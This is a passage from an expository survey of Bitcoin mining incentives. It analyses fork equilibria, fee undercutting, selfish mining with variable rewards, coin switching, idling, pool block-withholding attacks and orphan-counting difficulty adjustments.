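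In one equilibrium, all miners extend the original chain and everyone earns the maximum. A miner that builds elsewhere expects nobody to follow, so its block would be worth nothing. The basic model fixes the difficulty, so one miner's block takes no income from another. Miners therefore want to agree on a chain and do not compete for a share of it.

But the same wish to agree can produce forks. Suppose some public signal, unrelated to mining, leads every miner to expect the others to go back six blocks and start a new branch. Each does best to go along, since a block on the deserted branch would earn nothing. The miners who found the six abandoned blocks lose their rewards, and no miner gains anything.

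Biais and colleagues compare this with an accident in March 2013, when miners running an older version of Bitcoin's software rejected a block that the newer version accepted. The newer version's branch was longer and had most of the hash power. Yet BTC Guild, one of the largest pools, moved to the other branch after discussing it with developers, and the rest followed. The switch discarded more than 24 blocks, including some of BTC Guild's own. While the outcome was uncertain, the price of a bitcoin fell 25%, from about $48 to $36. A 2% fall would cancel the long-run gain of the open forker with 45% of the hash power, whose forks everyone can see.

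Forks can also last. Miners cannot sell their rewards immediately, so they have a vested interest in the chain that holds them. Biais and colleagues give an example with five identical miners, where V(k) is the value of a reward on a branch with k miners, and V(2) = 1.2, V(3) = 1.8 and V(4) = V(5) = 3. Three miners move to a new branch and two stay. Suppose that a miner is ten times as likely to find the next block as to be forced to sell first. If one of the two that stayed placed its next block on the new branch, the block's reward would be worth 0.6 more, or 6 when weighted by the odds. But if that miner then had to sell, the old branch would have only one supporter, and each reward the miner held there would lose 1.2. With more than five such rewards, it stays where it is. The three that moved have less to lose on the old branch. Such a fork requires at least four miners and leaves them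 worse off overall than a single chain would. Ethereum's 2016 split is a real example. In May 2018 the smaller chain, Ethereum Classic, still had about 3.5% of the larger one's hash power, and its coin sold for about 3% of the price.

A lone miner in this model has a reason to fork only if it gains something besides block rewards, for example by reversing a payment. With 15 equal miners, the payment would have to be worth about 30 block rewards. Biais and colleagues extend this to selfish mining, treating Eyal and Sirer's relative revenue as an extra motive to reduce other miners' profits. That is correct at a fixed difficulty, but once the difficulty adjusts, orphaning other miners' blocks raises a miner's own hourly income, so a miner can benefit without wanting to harm anyone. Later in the paper, Biais and colleagues let the difficulty respond to computing capacity, but they do not return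 to selfish mining.

Other papers question whether the longest-chain rule is as stable as the single-chain equilibrium suggests. *Finite blockchain games* (Ewerhart, 2020) shows that with a finite time horizon, following the rule is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because in some situations miners would do better to break it. *Achieving Consensus on Blockchains* (Ebrahimi, Guennewig and colleagues, 2025) finds that the rule fails to produce agreement when users differ enough from one another, and constructs other equilibrium strategies.

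## What changes when blocks are worth different amounts?

In most of the models so far, every accepted block pays the same, so a miner's share of the blocks is also its share of the income. Transaction fees vary between blocks, so the two shares can differ. A miner with four of ten accepted blocks earns 40% of the income if all ten pay the same, but could earn nearly all of it, or hardly any, if most of the fees are in one or two blocks.

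### Fees that build up between blocks

Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016), in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, study Bitcoin after the subsidy has run out. In their model, fees arrive at a steady rate of one unit per average block interval, and every block has room for all the waiting transactions. An honest miner includes them all, so its block's value is proportional to the time since the previous block. Because the times between blocks are exponentially distributed, 39% of blocks are worth less than half the average and 5% are worth more than three times the average. Right after a block there are no fees to collect, so a miner that pays for electricity would rather switch off for a while. Carlsten and colleagues call this pause a mining gap.

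Uneven rewards also give miners a reason to fork. Suppose the newest block has taken 100 units of fees and 5 more have arrived since. A miner that extends this block can earn 5. If it builds on the block before it instead, it can take 55 and leave 50 for whoever comes next. Carlsten and colleagues call this *undercutting*. A miner that only counts blocks has no such reason to fork, since either way it is trying to find one block.

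Whether undercutting works depends on the other miners. Under Bitcoin's default rule, they stay with the block they received first, so the undercutter usually loses. But when two chains are equally long, a miner gives up nothing by choosing the one that leaves more fees to collect. Carlsten and colleagues call such miners *petty compliant* and expect them to appear once most of their revenue comes from fees.

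Undercutting can be profitable even if most miners follow the default rule. Suppose that a fraction y of miners follow it and the rest are petty compliant. A small strategic miner can compare the fees that have arrived since the last block with the fees inside that block, then extend the chain if the first amount is larger and undercut if the second is larger. Both amounts are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. Extending the chain contributes 3/4 to the miner's average earnings. Undercutting would contribute another 3/4 if it always succeeded, but it succeeds only if a petty compliant miner finds the next block, so it contributes (1 − y) × 3/4. The total exceeds the 1 that the miner would earn by always extending the chain if y is below 2/3.

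In simulations where many small miners learn from experience, miners do best by leaving slightly more fees behind than the others, so they all leave more and more. With only eight miners, the less aggressive ones do better, because a large miner can protect a high-fee block by finding the next one itself. Carlsten and colleagues also prove that if miners are very small and fork off only the last block, an equilibrium exists in which every miner leaves some fees unclaimed and the expected backlog of fees after n blocks grows in proportion to √n.

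These results are weaker if transactions compete for space, because a full block leaves some fees for the next miner. Carlsten and colleagues expect the incentive to persist in a milder form. Of 1,000 blocks in July 2016, 702 were full, and the standard deviation of fees in those blocks was still about half the mean.

### Selfish mining for fees

When a block is orphaned, its subsidy is lost, but its transactions go into another block, whose miner collects the fees. A selfish miner that orphans other miners' blocks therefore increases the fees in its own blocks, while total fees per hour stay the same at any difficulty. The theorem that no strategy beats honest mining at a fixed difficulty does not apply, because it requires the fees in a block to be independent of how many blocks the miner gets accepted.

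The table shows the income per ten minutes of a selfish miner with α = 0.4 and γ = 0, as a fraction of what all miners would earn if everyone were honest. The figures for fees come from Carlsten and colleagues' formula.

| Source of income | Honest mining | Selfish mining before the difficulty adjusts | Selfish mining after it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy only | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.484 |
| Fees only | 0.400 | 0.496 | 0.496 |

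If blocks pay only fees, the strategy is profitable from the first day. If they pay both a subsidy and fees, the miner at first loses 0.059 of the subsidy and gains 0.096 of the fees, so it profits immediately if fees make up more than 38% of all rewards. In November 2026, fees made up about 0.6%.

The selfish miner's share of fees is also slightly larger than its share of blocks. While it has a long lead, only its own blocks will be accepted. It finds one every 2.5 turns on average, so each collects an average of 2.5 turns' worth of fees.

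A miner can do better still by hiding only blocks with low fees. Carlsten and colleagues propose that the miner publish a block at once if its fees exceed a cutoff β, and otherwise hide it as in selfish mining. A block found seconds after the previous one is almost worthless, so the miner risks almost nothing by hiding it and might gain a lead of two. This strategy beats honest mining at any share of hash power, even with γ = 0. With α = 1/3, the miner collects 38% of the fees, compared with a third from honest mining. By their formula, a miner with 10% of the hash power gains only 0.6%, and should hide only blocks found within about 75 seconds of the previous one.

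### Reward per unit of time

Market share is still a suitable objective in the fee-only model if it means the share of fees, because total fees are fixed. Bahrani and colleagues study the case where the total can change. Their *reward function* gives the amount a new block would pay if accepted. It can depend on the time, the chain as the miner sees it, the block the miner extends, the transactions it includes, and chance. This covers the subsidy, fees and *maximal extractable value* (MEV), the income a miner can make by choosing and ordering transactions. A miner's payoff is the long-run average reward per unit of time from its accepted blocks.

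An example helps show why they give up on market share. Two blocks might arrive over 20 minutes with gaps of ten minutes each, or with gaps of five and fifteen minutes. The average gap is the same, and a block that arrives after a ten-minute gap is worth 1 in every case.

| How the reward grows with the gap | Gaps of 10 and 10 minutes | Gaps of 5 and 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gap | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |
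| With the square of the gap | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 |
| With the square root of the gap | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.71 + 1.22 = 1.93 |

If the reward is proportional to the gap, the spacing doesn't matter, and the strategy with the largest share of the rewards earns the most. A subsidy doesn't change this once the difficulty has adjusted, because the number of accepted blocks per hour is then fixed too. But if the reward grows with the square of the gap, a strategy that gets 45% of the rewards with uneven spacing earns 1.125, more than one that gets 50% with even spacing, so a miner that maximised its share would choose the strategy that earns less.

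Bahrani and colleagues give real examples of rewards that grow faster or more slowly than linearly with the time since the previous block. The profit from trading between an exchange on the blockchain and one outside it can grow faster, as their prices drift apart. Fees grow more slowly if blocks have limited room, because a longer wait brings more transactions than a block can hold. Bahrani and colleagues also prove that a reward must grow linearly if it depends only on the time since the previous block (apart from chance) and remains available until somebody claims it. One block that takes 20 minutes must then pay as much in total as two blocks that take 5 and 15 minutes, and only linear growth makes this true for every way of splitting the time.

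Because rewards can depend on the length of each gap between blocks, the model also has to specify how fast miners find blocks. One calculation uses a reward that grows with the square of the gap, for the selfish miner with α = 0.4 and γ = 0. Before the difficulty adjusts, when accepted blocks are further apart, rewards total 44% more per hour than under honest mining. After the adjustment, they total only 1.6% more.

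Bahrani and colleagues analyse mining after difficulty has adjusted. They call the fraction of orphaned blocks λ, which is 1 − D, and let miners find blocks at a rate of 1/(1 − λ) per unit of time, so that accepted blocks arrive at a rate of 1. λ has to be consistent with the attacker's strategy, because it affects how fast blocks come, which affects how much they are worth and therefore how often the attacker hides one. Assuming that λ has settled also makes the timing of blocks independent of the miners' decisions, which makes the calculation manageable.

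### Three kinds of reward at once

Bahrani and colleagues then apply the cutoff strategy to a block that pays

C + t + E (the last part only with probability p),

where C is the subsidy, t is the time since the previous block, which stands for steadily arriving fees, and E is an occasional large reward. They set C = 1, E = 4 and p = 1/4, so that each part is worth 1 on average. The table gives the hash power share above which the best cutoff strategy earns more than honest mining.

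| Rewards the miner counts | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Subsidy and steady fees | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Subsidy, steady fees and large rewards | 0.18 | 0.09 |

With γ = 0, adding steady fees lowers the threshold by about 22%, and adding large rewards lowers it by another 31%. When rewards are spread more unevenly, the miner can gain more by publishing its high-reward blocks immediately and risking the low-reward ones.

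Bahrani and colleagues regard this as a reasonably realistic picture of Bitcoin's present rewards, but its weights put fees and large rewards at two thirds of a miner's income, about a hundred times their share in November 2026. With weights that matched present income, the threshold would be close to that of ordinary selfish mining. The table is a better guide to weeks of heavy congestion, or to the 2030s and 2040s if fees replace the subsidy.

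They also report that an attacker after large rewards can profit with less than 10% of the hash power. In the table, this holds at γ = 0.5 for a miner that counts all its income, but only narrowly. Their more general claim, that such an attacker profits with any share of the hash power, applies to a miner that counts only the large rewards. Three quarters of its blocks contain no large reward, so it can hide them without risking any income it counts, whereas a real miner would risk the subsidy in those blocks. Even when only large rewards count, the attacker does noticeably better than an honest miner only from about 10% of the hash power upwards.

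Large rewards do occur. On 22 August 2024, the Babylon protocol began letting bitcoin owners lock up their coins, with a total limit of 1,000 bitcoins. Users competed to get in before the limit was reached, and fees rose from 0.138 bitcoins in one block to 9.515 in the next and 15.551 in the one after. Over the seven blocks of the rush, fees averaged 9.64 bitcoins, so the subsidy of 3.125 bitcoins made up a quarter of the miners' income. A miner that found one of those blocks earned about as much as it would from four ordinary ones.

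Would it have paid to fork openly and replace such a block? Suppose the block is worth V and later blocks are worth v, and that the attacker gives up if the others find another block. It succeeds only if it finds the next two blocks itself, which has probability α², and it then collects V + v. The attempt takes 1 + α turns on average, and honest mining would have paid αv in each. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if α²(V + v) > (1 + α)αv, which simplifies to

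α > v/V.

If all blocks are worth the same, miners never fork to replace a rich one. During the Babylon rush, the next block was usually worth about as much as the last, so miners had little reason to fork. But if the final block of the rush was worth the average of 12.8 bitcoins and the next ones about 3.2, a miner with more than 25% of the hash power, as the largest pool has, would have gained by trying to replace it.

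Miners also knew in advance at which block height the Babylon rush would begin, so an attacker could have started building a hidden branch beforehand. The cutoff strategy doesn't allow for this because it depends only on the rewards in the current block. Miners' foresight can affect the threshold considerably. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) re-examines an earlier model, WeRLman, in which most transactions pay a fee of 1 and a few "whale" transactions pay 1 + F. Volatile fees lower the threshold in this model, but the paper argues that WeRLman's design exaggerates the effect, and it finds a higher threshold when miners cannot predict the large fees.

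### Discounting and halvings

The subsidy's halvings also make blocks worth different amounts over time. Arenas and colleagues combine this with *discounting*, the preference for money now over money later. Their miners receive the reward for a block in instalments, one for every turn the block stays on the accepted chain. Later instalments are worth less, and the owner gets the full reward only if the block stays on the chain forever. Miners in this model publish every block immediately, so they can deviate only by forking openly.

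In this model, forking is never more profitable than honest mining if the reward per block is constant, but it can be if the reward shrinks. Arenas and colleagues let the reward fall a little with each block, so that it halves every 210,000 blocks, and discount future income by about 2% a year. With 49.98% of the hash power, a miner that forks whenever someone else finds a block, and never gives up, does better than it would by mining honestly. A miner that tries to replace only the newest block, and gives up once the others have added more than four blocks, needs about 46.7%.

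An approximation shows why the two cases differ. Let r be the fraction by which the reward shrinks with each accepted block, and d the fraction by which income loses value with each turn. After n turns, the chain has grown by about Dn blocks, so the reward has shrunk to e^(−rDn) of its original size and the discount is e^(−dn). The miner earns GD rewards per turn, and adding these up over all future turns gives

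present value = GD / (rD + d).

If the reward is constant (r = 0), this is GD/d, and the miner should maximise revenue per turn, which it does best by mining honestly. If the miner is perfectly patient (d = 0), this is G/r, and the miner should maximise its market share. This is because a shrinking subsidy limits the number of coins that will ever exist, so orphaning a block only postpones the release of its coins, and a patient miner cares only about how many coins it ends up with.

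In Arenas and colleagues' calibration, r is between eight and nine times d, so the payoff is closer to market share. By this formula, a miner that gives up as soon as it is two blocks behind breaks even at about 45% of the hash power, so the 46.7% threshold applies only to the strategies they searched. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the same miner would be about 4% worse off than if it mined honestly. Their model has no difficulty adjustment, so a forker must wait years instead of weeks for its larger share to pay off.

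Discounting matters for selfish mining too, because the losses come before the gains. In the slides *Selfish Mining with a Financial Perspective*, Huang concludes that a miner who prefers early income needs more hash power to profit. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the hash power threshold for γ = 0 stays practically at one third. At 1% a day, the rate Lee (2026) uses in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, it rises to about 34.9%.

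A halving during the profit lag has a larger effect. The next one is due at block 1,050,000, about 500 days after mid-November 2026. Bai and colleagues' two selfish miners need 714 days to break even. If they started in mid-November 2026, the halving would cut their gains in half for the last 212 days, and they would break even about seven months later.

Lee uses a simpler test for deviation. A miner that delays publishing a block is more likely to lose it, so delaying is worthwhile only if the private gain is at least (e^(νw) − 1) times the block's total reward, where ν is the rate at which blocks arrive and w is the delay. For a ten-second delay, this is 1.7% of the reward. At November 2026 prices, that is about $3,400 with the subsidy and about $21 without it, if fees stay at their current level. Lee found no sign of large or lasting deviation around the 2024 halving, using a score of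 how closely blocks match the expected transactions as a proxy.

Lee's miners discount future income, but the discount rate doesn't affect their choice because Lee assumes that deviating changes only the current block's payoff. That assumption leaves out the difficulty adjustment and the gain from orphaning other miners' blocks. The test can therefore show when a delay is immediately profitable, but it can't detect strategies in which a miner loses money first and profits later, such as selfish mining for the subsidy.

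## Can a miner raise revenue by switching coins, idling machines or attacking a pool?

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that honest mining pays best at a fixed difficulty, assuming that a miner works on one coin, has constant costs per hour, and earns money only from blocks it finds itself. Real miners can mine other coins, turn machines off and join pools. Each of these can earn more than steady honest mining, and the first two break no protocol rules.

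### Switching coins

The same machines can mine Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash because the two coins use compatible puzzles. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco study a miner with a share α of Bitcoin's hash power who alternates between the coins, and they assume that both pay the same per hash. The miner leaves Bitcoin just after a difficulty adjustment. The remaining miners have 1 − α of the hash power, so they take 1/(1 − α) times as long as usual to find 2,016 blocks, and the difficulty then falls by a fraction α. The miner returns and mines honestly through the next epoch, which lasts 1 − α of the usual time. The difficulty recovers, and the miner leaves again.

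In units of one Bitcoin epoch's rewards, the miner earns α/(1 − α) while it is away and α once it is back. Had it stayed, it would have earned α for every standard epoch that passed. The difference is

[α/(1 − α) + α] − α[1/(1 − α) + (1 − α)] = α − α(1 − α) = α².

A miner with 40% of the hash power gains 0.16 of an epoch's rewards, or 323 blocks, every 32 days. It has no profit lag, because it never earns less than it would have earned by staying. This does not contradict the theorem, since the miner mines honestly in every epoch. A selfish miner loses some of its own blocks to lower the difficulty, whereas this miner's machines earn their usual income elsewhere while it waits for the difficulty to fall.

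Market share is a poor guide to revenue here. The miner finds none of Bitcoin's blocks in one epoch and 40% in the next, so its share over the two epochs is only 20%, but its revenue per unit of time rises by 18%.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco conclude that coin switching always earns more than selfish mining, but the revenue formula in their proof omits a factor α. With that factor restored, selfish mining earns more than coin switching for a miner with more than about 39% of the hash power if γ = 0, and for a miner of any size if γ = 1.

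Doger and Ulukus also calculate that loyal miners, who stay with Bitcoin throughout, gain exactly as much per unit of hash power as the switcher. During the long epoch, a loyal miner's machine earns its old rate because the difficulty has not changed. The switcher's machine earns the same rate on Bitcoin Cash. During the short epoch, both mine Bitcoin at the same lowered difficulty. With α = 0.4, every machine gains the equivalent of 5.6 days' income every 32 days. They expect this to attract more miners to Bitcoin, which would bring earnings down again.

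The assumption that Bitcoin Cash keeps paying the same is harder to defend. Doger and Ulukus base it on that coin's fast difficulty adjustment. But fast adjustment keeps a coin's total rewards per hour constant, so a newcomer dilutes everyone's income, including its own. Suppose the other coin has K times Bitcoin's hash power and its difficulty adjusts at once. The switcher then earns only K/(K + α) of its usual rate while it is away, and the strategy pays only if

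K > 1 + α²/(1 − α).

The other coin must therefore be bigger than Bitcoin. In December 2018, Bitcoin Cash had about a twentieth of Bitcoin's price and hash power. A miner with 10% of Bitcoin's hash power would have lost about two thirds of its income by moving there. It makes more sense to stay on the large coin and switch to the small one when its difficulty is low.

### Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash in practice

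In 2017, some miners switched back and forth between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, which *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls *fickle mining*. At first, Bitcoin Cash adjusted its difficulty every 2,016 blocks, with an emergency rule that lowered it sooner if blocks came too slowly. Whenever the difficulty dropped, switchers arrived and the network found 2,016 blocks within about three days. The difficulty then rose, the switchers left, and the remaining miners sometimes took about four hours to find a block. From 2 to 4 October 2017, only five miners worked on Bitcoin Cash, and two accounts found about 70% of its blocks.

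Kwon and colleagues model this as a game in which each miner mines only Bitcoin, mines only Bitcoin Cash, or switches between the two whenever their difficulties make it worthwhile. A miner's payoff is its income per unit of time, divided by its hash power. The model also includes factions that mine Bitcoin Cash however little it pays, because they want the coin to survive. Let one unit of Bitcoin Cash be worth k bitcoins. If all the other miners are very small and the factions hold little hash power, the game has two kinds of equilibrium.

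In one, no miner switches coins, and Bitcoin Cash attracts a fraction k/(1 + k) of the combined hash power, at which the two coins pay the same per hash. In the other, only the factions stay with Bitcoin Cash when its difficulty is high. If there are no factions, it has no miners.

Switchers can push the game towards the second outcome because the difficulty stays high after they leave. Bitcoin Cash's rewards are worth k times Bitcoin's, so they can support only about a fraction k of the hash power. If the switchers have more than that, they raise the difficulty so much each time they mine Bitcoin Cash that loyal miners earn less per hash than they would on Bitcoin. The loyal miners can then earn more by leaving or by switching too. By early November 2017, switchers had more than half of the two coins' combined hash power.

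On 13 November 2017, Bitcoin Cash began to adjust its difficulty after every block, and its hash power settled close to the stable equilibrium. Kwon and colleagues still warned in December 2018 that loyal miners would leave Bitcoin Cash if about 5% of the two coins' combined hash power switched between them automatically, since k, the price of Bitcoin Cash relative to Bitcoin, was then about 0.05.

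Revenue does not explain everything that miners did. Bitcoin Cash split in November 2018, and for nine days the rival factions ran far more machines than their coins' prices justified, each hoping to build the longest chain. The contest could not last because they were losing money.

### Turning machines off

A miner can also lower the difficulty by switching its machines off for an epoch. Doger and Ulukus credit this strategy, known as smart mining, to Goren and Spiegelman. The miner earns nothing during the pause, so the strategy can be profitable only if electricity is expensive.

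Let electricity cost a fraction c of the miner's honest income. If the miner idles for one epoch and mines in the next, its profit over the pair, before fixed costs, is α − cα(1 − α). Over the same period, steady mining would earn α(1 − c)[1/(1 − α) + (1 − α)]. Idling is better if

c > 1 − α(1 − α).

This threshold is 91% for a miner with 10% of the hash power and 76% for one with 40%. Albrecher and Goffard's estimate for 2020 was 92% for a miner with 10%, just above the threshold. Idling every other epoch would halve that miner's revenue per unit of time but raise its profit before fixed costs by 7%. Mining another coin during the pause would raise profit further if that coin pays more than the cost of electricity.

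*Energy Equilibria in Proof-of-Work Mining* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2019) analyses mining when every miner maximises its rewards minus its energy costs, divided by elapsed time.

In one model, two identical miners mine for two epochs, and the difficulty starts at the level that suits full power. Both run all their machines in the second epoch. They also do so in the first if energy at full power costs less than half of their income, but if it costs more, they idle some machines. When it costs 90%, each miner runs 52% of its machines in the model's first epoch, which then lasts 27 days, while the second lasts only 7. Each miner still finds half the blocks. Per unit of time, its revenue is 18% lower than at full power, but its profit is 2.6 times as high.

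Holding back works because the difficulty in the first epoch is already fixed. A miner spends the same energy on each block at any speed, but if it works slowly, each block in the next epoch takes less energy. The example is artificial in that the game ends before the miners face the high difficulty that their final effort creates.

In a longer game, Fiat and colleagues let each miner choose one level of hash power and keep it for good. In the unique equilibrium with n identical miners, the miners spend (n − 1)/n of all rewards on energy, and each makes a profit of 1/n² of a block reward per block. With ten miners, each makes 1% of a block reward per block. If they could sign a contract to run very few machines, each could make nearly 10%. At least two miners always take part in equilibrium, because a lone miner would run almost nothing and another would join to take advantage of the low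 difficulty.

This equilibrium no longer holds once miners can change their hash power between epochs. Suppose nine of the ten miners keep their hash power unchanged. The tenth does best to switch off every other epoch and run at √2 times the others' combined hash power in the epochs between. Epochs last 34 days when it is off and 6 days when it is mining. Its profit per unit of time is almost four times what it would earn by mining steadily, because it mines only when its absence in the previous epoch has lowered the difficulty.

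No ordinary miner could run more machines than all the others together, but Fiat and colleagues prove that steady mining is not an equilibrium among 23 or more miners even if each can expand to only about a third of the others' combined hash power. Any equilibrium in which miners do not randomise must then have hash power that changes between epochs, and such an equilibrium may not exist.

The theorem holds only if miners have a lot of idle capacity, which is expensive to own. The best-response calculation also relies on the conjecture that the best pattern repeats every two epochs, which Fiat and colleagues tested but could not prove. Other miners may also respond, and if half of them rested in odd epochs and half in even ones, total computing power would stay level and nobody would gain.

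### Hiding blocks from a pool

The assumption that a miner earns money only from the blocks it finds does not hold in pools. A pool's manager pays each member according to the number of *partial solutions* it submits. These solve an easier version of the puzzle, so they are frequent enough to measure a member's hash power, but they are not valid blocks. In *block withholding*, a member submits its partial solutions but discards any full solution it finds. It cannot keep the block for itself, because the block already names the pool as the recipient of the reward. The pool keeps paying the member, although the member contributes nothing. Doger and Ulukus cite the Eligius pool, which announced in 2014 that it had lost 300 bitcoins to such an attack.

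An attacker that puts all its machines into the victim pool loses money. *The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) considers a pool that sends only some of its machines into a rival. If each pool has 20% of the total hash power, Eyal's formulas show that the attacker earns the most by sending in machines with about 2.4% of the total. The table gives each group's revenue per unit of time and hash power, with honest mining as 1.

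| | Before the difficulty adjusts | After it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.987 | 1.011 |
| Members of the attacked pool | 0.893 | 0.915 |
| Miners outside both pools | 1.000 | 1.025 |

The attacker gains for much the same reason as the coin switcher. Some of its machines stop adding blocks to the chain, the difficulty falls, and those machines earn money another way in the meantime. But with plain withholding, outsiders always earn more per machine than the attacker, because the attacker's machines at home earn exactly what the outsiders' machines earn and those inside the rival pool earn less.

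Eyal's model assumes that the difficulty has already adjusted. Before then the attacker loses money, and in this example it takes about a month to break even. The other pool can attack too, and if both choose their best replies, each earns 0.93 and the outsiders earn 1.05. Each pool earns more by attacking, whatever the other does, so the pools face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if neither attacks, unless one has more than half of the hash power. The price of anarchy measures how much the pools lose by failing to cooperate, and *The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy* (2021) cites an upper bound of 3 for the two-pool game.

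A pool can tell that it is under attack by comparing the partial solutions it receives with the full ones, but it may not be able to identify the attacker, because an attacker can spread its machines over many small accounts and replace those accounts often. Eyal concludes that the pools of the time had apparently chosen not to attack one another.

### When a pool attack pays at once

Plain withholding wastes every full solution that the attacker finds inside the pool. In the *fork after withholding* variant, the attacker keeps such a solution in reserve. If someone outside the pool finds a block, the attacker immediately gives its solution to the manager, who publishes it. The chain forks, and if the pool's block wins, the attacker receives part of the reward. In *power adjusting withholding*, the attacker also moves more of its machines into the pool once it has a hidden solution, so that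 it submits more partial solutions and can claim a larger part of that reward.

Doger and Ulukus show that this last step can make the attack profitable before the difficulty adjusts. In their example, the attacker has 20% of the hash power, the pool's honest members have 4%, and γ = 0.75. The attacker starts with 1% of all hash power inside the pool. Over 100 turns, these machines earn about 0.8 blocks' worth of rewards from the honest members' finds, whereas they would have found one block outside the pool. They also find about one full solution, which the attacker hides. The attacker then moves nearly all its machines into the pool, which raises its average claim on the pool's reward from 20% to 74%. The hidden block wins a fork with a probability of 81%, in which case the pool pays the attacker a second time for the same machines.

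By Doger and Ulukus's formulas, the attacker ends the first epoch about three blocks ahead of honest mining and gains about eight blocks per epoch after the difficulty adjustment. They simulated 500 million blocks and confirmed that the attack can be profitable without any adjustment. Plain withholding and fork after withholding cannot be profitable without one, because in those attacks the attacker's claim does not grow while it hides the block.

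Small pools are the most vulnerable, since a given number of machines earns a larger share of a small pool's rewards. Against a sufficiently small pool, the attack can be profitable immediately, even if γ = 0.

### What should a pool attacker maximise?

Earlier studies of power adjusting withholding assume that the attacker maximises its market share. Doger and Ulukus point out that doing so may enrich the honest miners outside the pool more than the attacker, and they try two other objectives: the ratio of the attacker's share to the outsiders' share, and the attacker's revenue gain in the first epoch.

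The table uses their formulas for an attacker with 20% of the hash power, a pool whose honest members have another 20%, and γ = 0.1. The percentages are changes in revenue after the difficulty adjusts.

| The attacker maximises | Attacker | Outsiders | Honest pool members | Attacker's first-epoch loss | Breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its market share | +1.7% | +2.0% | −7.5% | 8 blocks | after 31 days |
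| The ratio of its share to the outsiders' | +1.1% | +0.8% | −3.5% | 1 block | after 18 days |

Maximising market share brings the attacker the highest long-run income, but the outsiders gain even more. If the attacker maximises the ratio, it gives up about a third of its gain but gains more than anyone else. It also wastes fewer machines inside the pool, so it loses less at the start and breaks even sooner. An attacker that runs its own pool has a reason to prefer the ratio, because a higher ratio helps the pool attract members.

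An attacker that maximises its first-epoch revenue wastes even less hash power. Against the pool in the table it can gain practically nothing before the adjustment, so it would hardly attack. Doger and Ulukus find that, against smaller pools, this objective yields an immediate profit in many cases where maximising market share would start with a loss. Even an attacker that maximises market share breaks even within about five weeks when γ is 0 or 0.5.

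## Which protocol changes make honest mining best under each objective?

Selfish mining pays because the difficulty formula ignores orphans and honest miners abandon their own blocks as soon as they see a longer chain. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco would change the formula to count orphans, which removes the gain in revenue per unit of time but not the gain in market share. Mueller-Frank and colleagues would instead keep the formula and make miners slower to switch chains, which removes both gains, provided that all blocks pay about the same.

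### Counting orphans

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proposed in 2018 to add the number of orphans found during an epoch, n′, to the 2,016 accepted blocks:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (2,016 + n′) × 10 minutes / elapsed time.

For this to work, the chain needs a record of the orphans. Any miner who learns of an orphan could include its header in the next block, which is enough to prove the work. Nodes would favour whichever of two equally long branches records more orphans, to encourage miners to report them.

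For a selfish miner with α = 0.4 and γ = 0, the first epoch lasts 19.9 days. Miners find about 2,860 blocks in that time, or one every ten minutes, so the new formula leaves the difficulty unchanged. The first epoch's losses then continue for as long as the attack does.

| Long-run result per ten minutes | Everyone honest | Selfish mining, present formula | Selfish mining, orphans counted |
|---|---|---|---|
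| Selfish miner's revenue | 0.400 | 0.484 | 0.341 |
| Other miners' revenue | 0.600 | 0.516 | 0.364 |
| Selfish miner's market share | 0.400 | 0.484 | 0.484 |

This protection would prolong the slowdown for users during an attack. At present, the difficulty adjustment returns the chain to its normal speed after 20 days. If the adjustment counted orphaned blocks, accepted blocks would keep arriving every 14 minutes until the attacker stopped.

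In *Block withholding resilience*, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove that no strategy earns more than honest mining under the new formula, whatever γ is. The main step is short. Per turn, the other miners find 1 − α blocks on average and publish them all, so the formula counts them whether or not the chain accepts them. Let a be the number of the deviating miner's blocks that the chain accepts per turn, which cannot exceed α. The formula counts at least 1 − α + a blocks per turn and allows ten minutes for each, so the miner earns at most

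a / (1 − α + a)

blocks per ten minutes. This fraction increases with a and equals α when a = α, which is what honest mining achieves.

The proof also covers a miner that hides its own orphans to lower the difficulty. Each hidden orphan saves ten minutes, which are worth α blocks, but the miner loses a whole block. In the "1+2" strategy, for example, the miner never publishes its hidden block if the strategy fails. By Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formulas, this strategy raises the market share of a miner with more than 41.4% of the hash power. A miner with 45% gets a share of 0.466, but it earns only 0.408 blocks per ten minutes when the difficulty adjustment counts orphans.

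They also show that honest mining remains optimal if the protocol pays the finder of each recorded orphan a fraction of the block reward, which would give miners a reason to report orphans. This orphan reward would also shrink the selfish miner's gain in share. If it were half the normal reward, the selfish miner in the example would lose 7% of its revenue instead of 15%, and the others would lose 20% instead of 39%. The selfish miner's share of all rewards would be 0.435. But a larger orphan reward makes the attack cheaper for a miner with another motive, such as reversing a payment.

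### What the count can miss

*Selfish Mining Time-Averaged Analysis in Bitcoin* (Sarenche, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes that counting orphans makes selfish mining completely unprofitable. It specifies which orphans can enter the calculation for the next epoch, tests two modified formulas, and finds a version of smart intermittent selfish mining that is profitable under them. It also describes an *orphan exclusion attack*, in which the attacker stops honest miners from reporting orphans. However, the gains are much smaller than under the present formula, and the paper concludes that orphan reporting can be an effective countermeasure.

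The profits presumably come from orphans that the formula misses or counts late, since a complete and prompt count would keep the difficulty constant. When the formula misses another miner's orphan, the attacker saves ten minutes, worth α blocks, without losing a block of its own. In the example, the selfish miner loses 5.9 of its own blocks per 100 found, so it needs 5.9/0.4 = 14.8 missed orphans to break even. The others lose 23.6 blocks, so selfish mining is profitable only if more than five eighths of their orphans go unreported. A miner with γ = 1 loses no blocks and would profit from every missed orphan.

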